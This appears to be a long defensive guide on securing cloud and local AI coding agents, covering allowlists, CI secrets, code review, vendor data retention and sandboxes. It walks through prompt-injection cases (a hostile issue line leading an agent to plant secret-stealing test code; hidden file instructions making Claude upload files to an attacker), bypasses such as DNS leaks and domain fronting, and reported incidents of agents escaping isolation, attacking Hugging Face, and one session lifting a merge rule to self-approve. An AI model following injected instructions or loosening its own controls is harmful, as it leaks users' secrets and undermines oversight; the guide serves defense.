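In Cursor, the developer should choose "Allowlist only" and add the provider's exact host, along with the package registry if the agent needs to install anything. In Copilot, the developer could turn off the recommended list, add the same hosts and avoid MCP servers that can fetch arbitrary pages.

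With Claude's "None" setting, the setup script can't download packages. Installing everything first and then switching to "None" would probably fail too, because changing the allowed hosts makes the setup script run again. The developer can instead keep "Limited", clear the package-manager box and list only the registry. If the test key is a network secret, the payment provider's host is allowed automatically.

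With any of these settings, the script from OpenAI's example couldn't reach the attacker's server. An agent following injected instructions could still write to the private repository, where the company's own staff would see the result.

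## How the agent's changes return to the codebase

A cloud session is only useful if the agent can send back its code. Even a vendor that blocks every web address and keeps every password off the session machine has to allow this, and other computers will then run the code. The code might be harmful because of a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake, and the session's isolation no longer protects the company once the code has left the machine.

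Suppose the agent in the running case corrects the missing cent but, because of a hostile line in the issue, also adds code to a test file. The code collects any passwords and keys it can find and tries to send them to a web address. This does little harm during the session, because the allowlist blocks the address and the machine holds almost nothing worth stealing. But the test file will run again on other machines before the fix reaches customers.

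### From the session to production

Code does nothing until it runs, so the risk at each step depends on whether a computer runs the code and what else that computer can reach.

| Step | Who or what acts | What the agent's code can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Push to a branch | The agent, through the vendor's systems | Nothing; GitHub only stores it |
| Pull request | The agent or the developer | Nothing |
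| Automated tests | A GitHub Actions runner | The secrets in the test workflow |
| Review | A colleague, an automated reviewer or both | Nothing, unless the reviewer runs the code |
| Merge | A person, a script or an agent | Nothing yet |
| Deployment | Often an automated job that the merge starts | Production servers, customer data and live payment keys |

After Copilot's agent finishes, the developer decides whether to open a pull request, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*. Claude users can also open one from the session's page after looking at the diff.

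As of 29 November 2026, Anthropic says that the diff shown before the first push lists Claude's own edits but omits changes made by commands Claude ran, such as a formatter. If a script had altered a test file, the developer wouldn't see that change in the diff. It's safer to have Claude commit and push everything before reading the diff.

### Test workflows and their secrets

Many teams have GitHub run their tests automatically when someone pushes code or opens a pull request. A workflow file in the repository lists the commands to run. Teams often use the same system to release software, so a workflow may have a deployment password or a token that can change the repository. The session machine never had these secrets, but the agent's code can still get them:

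1. The agent pushes its branch, and this triggers the test workflow.
2. GitHub starts a runner, and the workflow passes its secrets to the tests, often as environment variables.
3. The runner checks out the agent's branch and runs a command such as `npm test`.
4. The altered test file reads the secrets and sends them to the attacker. The session's allowlist doesn't apply to this machine.

Blocking changes to workflow files doesn't prevent this attack, because the workflow runs whatever tests the branch contains.

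GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. By default, Copilot's workflows don't run until a person with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub tells that person to inspect the changes first, especially any under `.github/workflows/`. In the running case, the test files need the same attention.

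Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to turn off the approval required before Copilot's tests run. The tests then start without a wait, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its Actions secrets. Without the approval, no one checks the code before it runs. A reviewer who later finds hostile code can still refuse to merge it, but an attacker may already have the secrets.

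A team can have fast tests without this risk if it keeps valuable secrets out of the test workflow. GitHub lets a team restrict deployment secrets to jobs that run from `main`, so code on an unmerged branch can't get them.

Other vendors' agents may not have to wait for approval. Claude's proxy pushes with the developer's credential, so GitHub probably treats the push as the developer's own and starts the tests at once. By default, anyone with write access can trigger workflows. In June, GitHub (2026) announced rules on which people and events can trigger them. A company could use these rules to stop Copilot or a vendor's GitHub App from triggering workflows, but the rules can't distinguish a developer from an agent using that developer's account. They can still protect releases, and in its March roadmap GitHub (2026) gave the example of letting only maintainers start a workflow by hand.

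### Approving and merging

As of June 2026, GitHub doesn't let Copilot mark its draft pull requests as ready for review, approve them or merge them. The person who asked for the change can't approve the pull request either. Otherwise, in a repository that requires one approval, a developer could have Copilot write code and then give the only approval it needs. Anyone who creates an automation that starts Copilot on a schedule is also barred from approving the pull requests it produces.

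The ban on approving one's own request matters only if the repository requires an approval. If it doesn't, the developer can probably merge Copilot's work without a colleague seeing it.

Copilot also checks its own code before it finishes. It scans for security flaws with CodeQL, compares new dependencies with a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, searches for exposed secrets, and has the code reviewed by Copilot code review, GitHub's automated reviewer. These checks should catch many ordinary mistakes, but they are less likely to catch a change that is harmful only in context, such as one that sends a refund to the wrong customer.

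GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that the automated reviewer's approvals can count toward the required number. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. The announcement makes no exception for pull requests that the Copilot cloud agent wrote. A team that requires only one approval should check whether Copilot can supply both the code and the approval, because a person could then merge the code without reviewing it.

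With other products, who can approve the pull request depends on which account opens it. GitHub doesn't let developers approve pull requests opened from their own accounts, so a colleague has to. If the vendor's app opens the pull request under the app's name, the developer who requested the work may be able to approve it alone.

#### Agents that approve through a person's account

All these rules assume that a GitHub account stands for a person. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied his own startup, where agents worked through the accounts of a three-person engineering team. Many Claude Code sessions used Manji's account, which had administrator rights. From 3 October 2026, the company consistently enforced a rule that every change to `main` needed a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. Over the next two weeks, all 263 merges, excluding a dependency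 bot's updates, satisfied the rule, but 71 of them (27 percent) were approved only by an agent using Manji's account.

Some of the agents' approvals relayed Manji's decisions, and others were decisions he had left to the agents. GitHub recorded both the same way, and he kept no record of which was which. The agents could also change the rule. On 25 September, one session lifted it for administrators, and that session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring it about two hours later.

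Manji studied his own work at a single small company, and he used Claude Code's command-line version, not cloud sessions. But a cloud session could cause the same problem if the vendor's proxy attaches a developer's credential and doesn't block approvals. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and requiring approval from a "code owner" on a list that contains only people. His company hadn't yet tried this.

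### How thoroughly people review agents' code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61 percent had no recorded review, and another 23 percent had reviews only from other agents. People visibly took part in 16 percent.

In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in reviewing similar shares of each, 30.1 percent of the agents' and 30.8 percent of the people's. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2 percent on people's. The study's figures would miss any maintainer who read the code carefully and left no comment.

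*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that human review of coding agents' pull requests has become more common. In the public projects studied, more than half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14 percent, roughly the same as for people's pull requests.

The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine the code in 40.1 percent of the agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5 percent. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. Review by a second person protects better against prompt injection, because the developer may have given the agent a hostile issue without noticing anything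 wrong.

Reviewers may also become less careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests over seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each done at least ten. The approval rate across all reviewers rose from 30.1 percent in their earlier reviews to 36.8 percent in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

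Better code from the agents could explain both changes, and the study didn't measure code quality. But approval rates for people's pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, who found that people took 11.8 percent more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers paid closer attention, or just that the code had more faults to fix.

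These findings can all be true if more pull requests now get a human review but experienced reviewers look less closely. None of the studies tested whether reviewers would notice a planted harmful change, so the company can't use them to estimate how likely a reviewer is to catch the extra lines in the test file.

Even when a human does approve a change, they may not have read all of it. One of the two engineers Manji surveyed usually reads "a good part of the diff, but not every line", and has review agents read it and draft the comments. Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Code team still reviews critical changes by hand but increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers". Refund code should count as critical at any company. A one-cent correction should also be short, which makes unrelated lines easier to spot.

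### Comments that start a deployment

Some teams deploy by commenting on a pull request. Atlantis, for example, lets them do this with Terraform, a tool that creates and changes cloud servers according to text files. When an authorized person comments `atlantis apply`, Atlantis makes the changes, often before anyone has merged the pull request.

Claude's auto-fix feature, which watches a pull request and responds to failed tests and review comments, is risky in repositories where comments can trigger deployments or other workflows. Claude may reply to a reviewer, and Anthropic posts the reply through the user's GitHub account. Human readers can see a label showing that Claude wrote it, but a deployment tool that checks only the username and the command would treat the reply as the developer's own. A badly written workflow that searches comments for a phrase could also be triggered by a reply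 that only quotes the phrase.

Anthropic warns that these replies can trigger Atlantis, Terraform Cloud and custom workflows that run on comments. It advises users to review a repository's automation before turning on auto-fix, and to consider leaving auto-fix off where a comment can deploy infrastructure or run privileged operations. Requiring a review before merging may not prevent such a deployment, because a comment can start it without a merge.

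### Signed commits and session links

Git lets anyone enter any name as a commit's author, so a person can easily fake a commit from Copilot. To make such fakes detectable, the vendor's system uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the contents of Copilot's real commits. GitHub checks the signature with the matching public key and, if it is valid, marks the commit "Verified".

Copilot has signed all its commits since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Before then, it couldn't work in repositories that require signed commits. A company that relied on this requirement to keep Copilot out now needs another setting. Cursor also signs every cloud agent's commits, using a key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without revealing the key. Anthropic keeps its signing keys outside the session machine.

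A valid signature shows which system made the commit and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the change is safe. In the running example, the hostile lines would still get the "Verified" mark because the agent did write them. An attacker who controls the session doesn't need to steal the signing key if the vendor signs whatever the agent commits.

Session links are more useful to a reviewer. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that each Copilot commit message now links to the full log of the session. Copilot is the commit's author, and the person who assigned the task is its co-author. A reviewer who wonders why a refund fix changes an unrelated test can check the log to see what the agent read and which commands it ran. If someone opens the log, it might reveal the hostile line in the issue.

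Attribution is much less reliable when agents work through people's accounts. Of the 786 merged pull requests in Manji's study, only 229 had an explicit sign that an agent was involved. Another 428 came from his account with no such sign. Saved session records covered 342 of those 428 and showed that an agent had opened 330 of the 342.

### Running the returned code on the laptop

Downloading the agent's branch is fairly safe, since Git mostly copies files. Running the branch's tests is riskier, because when the developer types `npm test` in an ordinary terminal, the test code can access everything the developer's account can. A local sandbox for the coding agent doesn't prevent this, because the developer, not the agent, started the command.

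In the running example, a single local test run lets the hostile lines in the agent's code read the SSH key for 40 repositories and the AWS administrator's profile, query the customer database, and contact internal servers through the VPN. The agent had no access to any of these in the cloud session.

Installing the branch's packages or starting the application carries the same risk. Opening the branch in Claude Code does too if the agent has added a hook to the project's settings, because hooks run outside the local sandbox. It is easy to open the branch by accident with `--teleport`, which can fetch it along with the session's conversation.

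Reviewers who are told never to run the code could miss some problems, though. An engineer in Manji's study ran an agent's test five times locally, and it failed three times, although it had passed on GitHub. Both engineers said reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values.

Reviewers can test the agent's changes on another machine. For the refund fix, a colleague can start a fresh cloud session on the agent's branch, with the same strict allowlist and the payment provider's test key, and run the tests there. A container on the laptop also works if it has no access to the home directory, the Docker socket, the local database or the VPN. If the developer has to run the code directly on the laptop, someone should first read the whole diff, including the tests, the package scripts and any hooks.

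## What the vendor must be trusted with

A developer who runs a coding agent on a laptop already trusts the vendor with some code, because the model receives every file the agent reads. A cloud session also gives the vendor a copy of the whole repository, usually with its history, along with any secrets the session uses and the ability to push changes. The customer depends on the vendor to isolate customers' session machines from each other, protect the code and tokens it stores, limit what its staff and business do with that data, and enforce the restrictions it advertises. Customers can check some of these protections much better than others.

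### Keeping customers' machines apart

Hostile code that escapes from a local sandbox runs in the developer's account. In the running example, it could use the SSH key, the AWS profile and the VPN connection. That is serious, but it is only one person's access, and the attacker first has to get hostile content to that person's agent.

An escape from a session machine can begin with a complete stranger:

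1. The attacker opens an account with the vendor and starts a session. There is no need to trick anyone's agent, since the vendor lets every customer run commands.
2. The attacker's code uses a flaw in the software that separates the session machines and takes control of the physical server.
3. From there it reads the memory and disks of other customers' sessions on the same server. It could also change their files before the agents commit them, and the vendor might then sign the altered commits as usual.
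4. The attacker looks for a route from the server to the vendor's internal services, such as the one that issues repository tokens.

A company can lose its code this way even if its own agents never read any hostile text. A credential proxy limits the damage in the third step, because the neighbouring machines then hold code but no GitHub login.

The second step is harder against some designs than others. Cognition, which sells its own agent, warns in *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* that containers share a kernel, so one compromised session can access the files, credentials and network connections of every other container. This slightly overstates the risk, since the attacker still needs a kernel flaw or a configuration mistake. But sharing a kernel is risky because it offers ordinary programs hundreds of functions, any of which might have a flaw. A virtual machine exposes much less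 of the host, and Cognition calls separation by virtual machine the industry consensus for running untrusted code.

Of the five vendors, Cursor gives the most detail. As of September 2026, Cursor runs each agent in its own small virtual machine based on Firecracker, open-source software that Amazon developed for this purpose. These machines are in a different AWS account from Cursor's other production systems. The separate account defends against the fourth step, but it doesn't isolate customers from each other, since all their machines are in it.

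OpenAI says Codex cloud's containers are isolated and prevent access to unrelated data. That description leaves open whether two customers' containers ever share a kernel, and a company with sensitive code should ask OpenAI about that first. Anthropic promises a fresh virtual machine for each session, and Google promises one for each task. GitHub describes the cloud sandboxes in its command-line version of Copilot as "fully isolated", which doesn't specify how they are isolated.

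Customers can't reasonably test a vendor's security themselves, because a real test would mean attacking a server that other companies are using, so they have to rely on outside auditors. Cursor says it complies with SOC 2 Type 2, an audit of whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months, and that outside specialists try to break into its systems at least once a year.

An audit is useful only if it covers the product the customer uses. *Codex Enterprise Compliance* (Vaughan, 2026) gives January to June 2025 as the period of OpenAI's most recent audit report. Codex cloud launched as a research preview on 16 May 2025, so that audit could have covered at most its first six weeks or so. It also lists certificates for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A customer should ask whether the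 auditors examined the cloud containers as part of ChatGPT Enterprise, and whether anyone has tried to break out of one.

### How long the vendor keeps the code

Deleting the session machine quickly gives little protection if the vendor keeps copies of its disk or of the conversation, which contains much of the same code. An attacker who breaks into the vendor's storage can then get code from sessions that ended long ago.

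| Product | Saved machine or setup | Conversations and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Container cache, up to 12 hours | ChatGPT Enterprise's retention policy, for customers on that plan |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Setup snapshot, about 7 days; files of a paused session until Anthropic reclaims the machine | 30 days, or 5 years for consumer accounts that allow training |
| Copilot cloud agent | Ephemeral environment | On business plans, 28 days for prompts and 2 years for usage data; session logs have a separate rule |
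| Cursor cloud agents | Disk snapshot, until 90 days without use | Indefinitely by default |
| Jules | Setup snapshot, with no expiry described | Included in the user's export, with no period described |

The Copilot figures come from Microsoft. The 28 days apply to use outside a code editor, and Microsoft says that GitHub retains nothing for prompts typed in the editor's chat.

Cursor extends a snapshot's 90-day life by another 90 days every time an agent starts or resumes from it, so a snapshot that a team uses every week might never expire. The customer can't delete it on demand either. Cursor's Delete Agent API removes the transcript and the artifacts, such as screenshots, but leaves the snapshot. In the running case, a developer who finds an old production password in the repository's history can't remove it from Cursor's storage that day. The company has to cancel the password, which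 it should do anyway, and stop using the snapshot so that the 90 days can run out.

Some enterprise customers can also set a 90-day limit on transcripts, which was in early access as of September 2026, but the limit doesn't affect snapshots. Enterprise customers can also supply their own encryption key. If that key covers the snapshots, withdrawing it should make them unreadable, but doing so would probably stop the team's agents too, so it is a measure for emergencies.

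Anthropic now promises less about deleting cloned code. Its older *Data policies* said that Anthropic automatically deleted the clone on a session's virtual machine when the session finished. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Data usage* no longer includes this statement and applies the account's general retention rules to "code and session data". This fits with Anthropic now keeping the files of a paused session.

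A developer can also extend the usual 30-day retention period without asking anyone, because Anthropic keeps transcripts sent with Claude Code's `/feedback` command for 5 years.

For Codex, "Reset cache" clears the saved container, but deleting the conversation is less straightforward. In *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports that they couldn't find a public document on whether ordinary deletion rules apply to the history of cloud sessions. One user's failed search is weak evidence that no such document exists. A company can resolve the uncertainty by asking for a retention period in its contract.

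When Google launched Jules, it promised that users' data "stays isolated within the execution environment", in Korevec's words. But Google evidently stores much of it outside the virtual machines. According to TechRadar, the export tool released with the shutdown announcement produces every session's prompt, plan, activity log and code patches, along with memories, setup scripts and environment variables. Users should check the exported folder for passwords, because the export may copy secrets from the cloud to their laptops, and running sessions in the cloud was supposed to keep secrets off those machines.

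Claude Code's local version also saves transcripts on the developer's laptop as plain text for 30 days by default. Any program running under the developer's account can read them.

### How a saved environment can carry a harmful change

A cache is also a way for one session to affect another. Suppose a company uses Codex, and an attacker has just published a malicious version of a library that the project needs:

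1. At nine in the morning, a developer starts a task. Codex clones the default branch and runs the setup script, which downloads the malicious version.
2. The library's installation script changes a program outside the project folder, such as the one that runs tests.
3. Codex caches the container in this state.
4. At eleven, the registry removes the malicious version.
5. At three, a colleague starts another task in the same environment. Codex resumes the cached container and checks out the colleague's branch. This replaces project files but leaves the altered test program alone.
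6. The test program adds a few lines to the colleague's code or reports that a failing test has passed.

On business and enterprise plans, Codex shares an environment's cache among everyone with access to that environment. An altered program in the cache can therefore reach someone who never downloaded anything malicious, even when a fresh installation would be safe. With Codex's default settings, the program couldn't send code to the internet, but it could still tamper with the pull request.

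Anyone who hears about the bad library before the cache expires can reset the cache. OpenAI also discards it automatically when a user changes the setup script, variables or secrets. Replacing a stolen registry token in the settings therefore removes the cached container, which might contain a copy of the old token.

Anthropic reuses its setup snapshot for about seven days, so a bad package in the snapshot can stay in use that long. Anthropic takes the snapshot after the setup script runs and before Claude starts, and software that Claude installs during a session doesn't carry over to other sessions. A prompt injection in one session therefore can't use the snapshot to plant a program in the next. Anthropic doesn't describe a reset button, but it rebuilds the snapshot after any change to the setup script or the allowed hosts, so a small edit should be enough to force a rebuild.

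Google doesn't describe an expiry for Jules snapshots, so a user who hears of a malicious package should run the setup again. A team using Cursor should rebuild its environment from a clean starting point, since the old snapshot could remain for months after the incident.

A company can use a harmless file to test whether changes to its own environment carry over between sessions, much as it can test for leftover setup secrets. The setup script writes the file outside the project folder, and a colleague looks for it in a later session. Repeating the test with a file the agent writes while working shows whether the agent's changes carry over too. The problem is worse on laptops, where a program that a malicious package changed may still be there months later.

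### Training and staff access

If a vendor trained a model on a company's private code, the model might later reproduce parts of it for someone else. The company would have almost no way to detect or prove this, so it relies on contract terms that prohibit training and on each developer using an account those terms cover.

Anthropic doesn't train on code from Team, Enterprise and API customers unless they opt in. Free, Pro and Max users choose in their privacy settings whether to allow training. If the developer in the running case starts a session from a personal Pro account with the training setting on, Anthropic can train on the company's code and keep it for five years, even if the company has an Enterprise contract with stricter terms.

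OpenAI's rule is similar. According to the OpenAI help pages that the same forum user quotes, OpenAI does not train on Business, Enterprise and Edu data by default, but it may train on Plus and Pro conversations unless the user turns training off.

Google's training policy for Jules depends on whether a repository is public or private, not on the user's plan. Google says that Jules doesn't train on private repositories. According to HotHardware's *Google Jules Autonomous Coding Agent Exits Beta With New Pricing And Features*, Google gave this assurance after some users found the original privacy policy confusing, and said it would train only on public repositories.

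Cursor promises no training when its Privacy Mode is on. With the mode off, it collects prompts and development environments to improve the product. If a developer starts an agent with Privacy Mode off and then turns the mode on, that agent continues under the old setting until it finishes. An administrator can prevent this by enforcing the mode for the whole organization.

Even in Privacy Mode, Cursor stores the transcripts and disk snapshots, which cloud agents need to work. According to a reply in *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a thread on Cursor's forum, Privacy Mode and Cursor's zero-retention agreements with model providers apply to the data sent to models, which is separate from this storage. Cursor's older "Legacy" Privacy Mode forbids such storage, and cloud agents don't run under it.

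Cursor says that its employees can't access code inside the virtual machines and that its security team monitors attempts to do so. That wording covers only the machines. Cursor stores transcripts, which also contain code, in its own backend, so a customer should ask whether the same rule applies there. An auditor can examine these controls, but the customer will see at most the auditor's report.

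### Customers excluded from cloud sessions

Under a zero data retention agreement, the vendor doesn't store an organization's prompts or answers after responding. As of 29 November 2026, Anthropic doesn't allow cloud sessions for organizations that have this agreement, use its configuration for HIPAA (the US health-privacy law), or manage their own encryption keys.

The first exclusion exists because a developer can close the laptop and read the conversation the next day only if Anthropic has stored it. Anthropic therefore turns off features that need stored prompts. It does this on its own servers, so changing a setting on a laptop can't turn them back on.

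A hospital or a bank may have the strongest reasons to keep a coding agent off staff laptops and still be unable to run it on a vendor's machines. HIPAA customers can use Claude Code locally under their agreement with Anthropic, which leaves them with the local sandbox and its weaknesses.

Staff might instead start cloud sessions from personal accounts, which the organization's zero-retention terms don't cover. Anthropic's managed settings `forceLoginMethod` and `forceLoginOrgUUID` can require developers to log in to Claude Code through the organization, but only on managed laptops, so the company also needs to control who can connect its repositories from a browser.

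OpenAI makes a similar distinction, but less visibly. According to its guide for ChatGPT Enterprise administrators, OpenAI offers zero data retention for the command-line and editor versions of Codex, while retention otherwise follows ChatGPT Enterprise policies. A company that approved local Codex because OpenAI retained nothing should review the product again before allowing cloud tasks.

Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if it flags the session for violating its usage policy.

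### New terms and new owners

Retention terms can change after a customer has signed up. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention requirement for its most capable models that applied even to organizations with zero retention. Anthropic expected customers to dislike the requirement but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

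OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) took a different approach to the same problem, previewing a safety system that looks for dangerous patterns across several interactions while remaining compatible with zero retention. Both policies concern requests to the model. They don't give cloud sessions zero retention, because the saved conversation and disk are separate copies.

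The vendor can also change owners. SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

The purchase affects customers in two ways. Cursor keeps transcripts indefinitely by default, so under its new owner it still holds conversations from before the sale, unless the customer deleted them. The purchase doesn't by itself cancel Cursor's promises about training and staff access, but the new owner can influence what Cursor promises next. And if OpenAI's models disappear from Cursor, a team that used them would have to send its code to another model provider, possibly under different terms. Cursor says most of its models run under zero-retention agreements, so the team would need to check whether its new model is an exception.

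A company can ask for the contract to include notice of a change in the vendor's ownership, a right to leave, and written confirmation that the vendor has deleted its data. It can also delete old transcripts regularly, which works whoever owns the vendor. If it leaves, it should remove the vendor's GitHub app and cancel any keys stored with the vendor, without waiting for the vendor to act.

### Whether the advertised limits work

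A customer who trusts a broken network allowlist may be worse off than one who knows the network is open. In 2026, the companies that build the agents had several failures of this kind.

In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI reported that its own agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported the same month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

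At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

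None of these incidents happened in a customer session. The July agents had been given hacking tasks, unlike an agent fixing a refund error, and test environments may have quite different network controls from the commercial products. The incidents therefore aren't evidence that one customer's session has ever reached another customer's code, and they can't be used to estimate how often that might happen.

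These cases do show that companies with excellent engineers can wrongly believe an environment is closed. The Hugging Face case is the most relevant to customer isolation, because the agents were supposed to be separated from each other as well as from the internet. It also gives reason to doubt that an agent will stay within its limits just because nobody has attacked it. A customer session might have similar gaps that most coding tasks would never reveal.

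Customers can test many of these limits from inside their own sessions. Besides the tests for leftover secrets and unattached repositories, the company in the running case could ask the agent to contact one of the company's own web servers that isn't on the allowlist. It could also ask the agent to look up a made-up name, such as `test123.example.com`, in a domain whose name server the company runs.

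This lookup can reveal a less obvious leak. Before connecting to a website, a computer requests the site's numeric address from a name server. If the session's network forwards that request to the company's name server, the text `test123` has left the session, even if the allowlist blocks the connection. An attacker with a similar domain could use these requests to collect a password a few characters at a time.

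These tests are worth repeating every month or so because settings and defaults change. Anthropic's documentation on branch limits, for example, changed within four months in 2026. A passed test shows that the limit stops an ordinary request. It doesn't rule out a cleverer way around the limit, and looking for one takes a specialist.

Logs help find problems that the tests miss. GitHub provides session logs for Copilot and audit events for administrators. Cursor's Enterprise customers can send audit logs, which cover logins and administrative changes, to their own storage. But the vendor produces these records, so a fault in its systems could affect them too. A company using Cursor, Claude, Codex or Jules can check the vendor's logs against GitHub's separate record of pushes and pull requests. If GitHub shows a push that no session log explains, the company should investigate it.

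### One vendor or thousands of laptops

The vendors have a good answer to much of this, because the usual alternative to their machines is a large number of laptops that developers have configured themselves, not perfect security. Cursor argues that an unattended agent in an isolated machine, with limited network access and few permissions, can be more tightly controlled than an agent on a typical laptop with full internet access. This is fair, although Cursor leaves the network open by default and the customer has to restrict it.

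The vendor can employ staff solely to maintain session machines. When someone finds a flaw in the isolation software, those staff can update every server within days, while a fix for a local sandbox has to reach each laptop separately. Cursor also uses this argument against customers running the machines themselves, because customers would then have to do the patching and monitoring.

Hostile code that takes over a developer's account can delete the transcripts on the laptop, but code on a session machine can't easily alter logs that the vendor stores elsewhere. Because the vendor holds logs from many customers, it may also notice an attack on several of them before any one customer does.

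When one vendor hosts many customers, a rare failure does much more damage. One wrong rule in the vendor's proxy can leave every customer's sessions unprotected at once, and a break-in at its token store could expose thousands of companies. Attackers will therefore put far more effort into breaching such a vendor than one developer's laptop.

As a hypothetical example, if a company has 500 developers and each laptop has a 2 percent chance per year that an attacker steals something through a badly configured local agent, the company should expect 10 thefts a year. If the vendor has a 1 percent chance per year of a failure that exposes the company's code, the company should expect 0.01 such failures a year. With these numbers, laptops are the better choice only if a vendor failure would do more than 1,000 times as much damage as an average laptop theft.

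If careful hardening cuts the risk per laptop to 0.02 percent, the company should expect one theft in ten years, and a failure at the vendor would need to cost only 10 times as much as a theft to match its expected loss. That is plausible for a company whose main asset is one secret codebase, but less so for the company in the running case, because a single laptop there holds an AWS administrator's profile and customer records, while the vendor would hold one repository and a test key.

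The real probabilities are unknown, and a vendor's chance of failure may be higher than 1 percent a year. But the calculation shows why a customer might reasonably accept a concentration of risk that would worry a government. The customer cares mainly about its own chance of a loss, which a good vendor may well reduce. It bears only a small part of the harm when thousands of other companies lose their code on the same day.

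## Remote machine, hardened local sandbox, or both

A cloud session keeps the SSH key, AWS profile and customer records on the developer's laptop away from the agent, but it gives the vendor a copy of the code. A developer who doesn't want that can run the agent in a sandbox on the laptop instead. How well this protects the credentials and records depends on the sandbox and, even more, on its settings.

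### What the local sandboxes restrict

The table compares the sandboxes built into the command-line versions of Codex and Claude Code. It draws mainly on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, both as of May 2026, and includes later changes to Claude Code.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Default state | On | Off |
| Files that commands can change | Project and temporary folders, except `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Project and temporary folders |
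| Files that commands can read | Most of the computer, unless a profile denies a path | Most of the computer, unless a setting denies a path |
| Network access for commands | None | Only approved hosts, with a prompt for each new one |
| Native Windows | Supported | Not supported; needs WSL2, a container or a virtual machine |

Codex protects the `.git` folder because it can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. If an agent could write a hook, that hook could run outside the sandbox when the developer later makes a commit.

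Restricting reads should be the first change to either sandbox, and the programming blog Arrange Act Assert recommends starting with credential files. In OpenAI's Codex, users can deny reads of exact paths or patterns in a named profile.

A developer who sets `network_access = true` in Codex so that the agent can install one package gives commands unrestricted network access, because the filter that applies an allowlist is a separate feature and is off by default. When the filter is on, Codex also blocks private addresses, including public hostnames that resolve to them.

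Claude Code has an allowlist from the start, but its proxy checks only the host name a program gives and doesn't decrypt the traffic. A program might name a permitted host while its encrypted request is for a different site on the same hosting service, which is called domain fronting. For stronger protection, Anthropic suggests a custom proxy that decrypts traffic.

Claude can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false removes that option, and setting `failIfUnavailable` to true stops Claude Code from running commands unprotected when the sandbox can't start.

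#### Putting the whole agent inside

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a sandbox runtime, started with `srt claude`, that also covers the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers outside the built-in sandbox. As of 25 November 2026, it was a beta research preview. A developer would set it up roughly like this:

1. Block reads of the home directory, then reopen the project and the files Claude Code itself needs.
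2. Allow writes to the project, a temporary folder and Claude Code's own settings folder.
3. Within those folders, deny writes to any file from which Claude Code loads hooks or permissions. Otherwise a hostile session could plant a hook that runs unprotected the next time.
4. Allow the package registry and the hosts Claude Code uses to reach its model.

If the default settings file is missing, the runtime still starts and blocks the network and most writes, but it doesn't apply the developer's read restrictions. A successful start therefore doesn't prove that those restrictions loaded.

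The fourth step adds a risk, because every command in the sandbox can then contact Anthropic's API. *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack that used the same access in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the allowlist let the traffic through. Anthropic fixed this in Cowork with a proxy that rejects any key except the session's own. A developer who wraps Claude Code locally may not have the same protection. Running the built-in sandbox inside a container or virtual machine helps, because the built-in sandbox's allowlist for commands can leave out Anthropic's API.

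### What fewer permission prompts show about security

Anthropic reported on 20 October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use, but it did not say how many people used it, for how long, or with what settings. The figure measures the drop in interruptions, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

Fewer prompts could still improve security. According to Anthropic, users approved about 93 percent of prompts and paid less attention the more they saw. Suppose a developer would normally get 100 prompts and refuse 7. With 84 fewer, 16 remain, and the developer may read those more carefully. But some of the 7 commands might now run automatically, and the file and network limits would have to contain them. The two published percentages don't show how often that happens.

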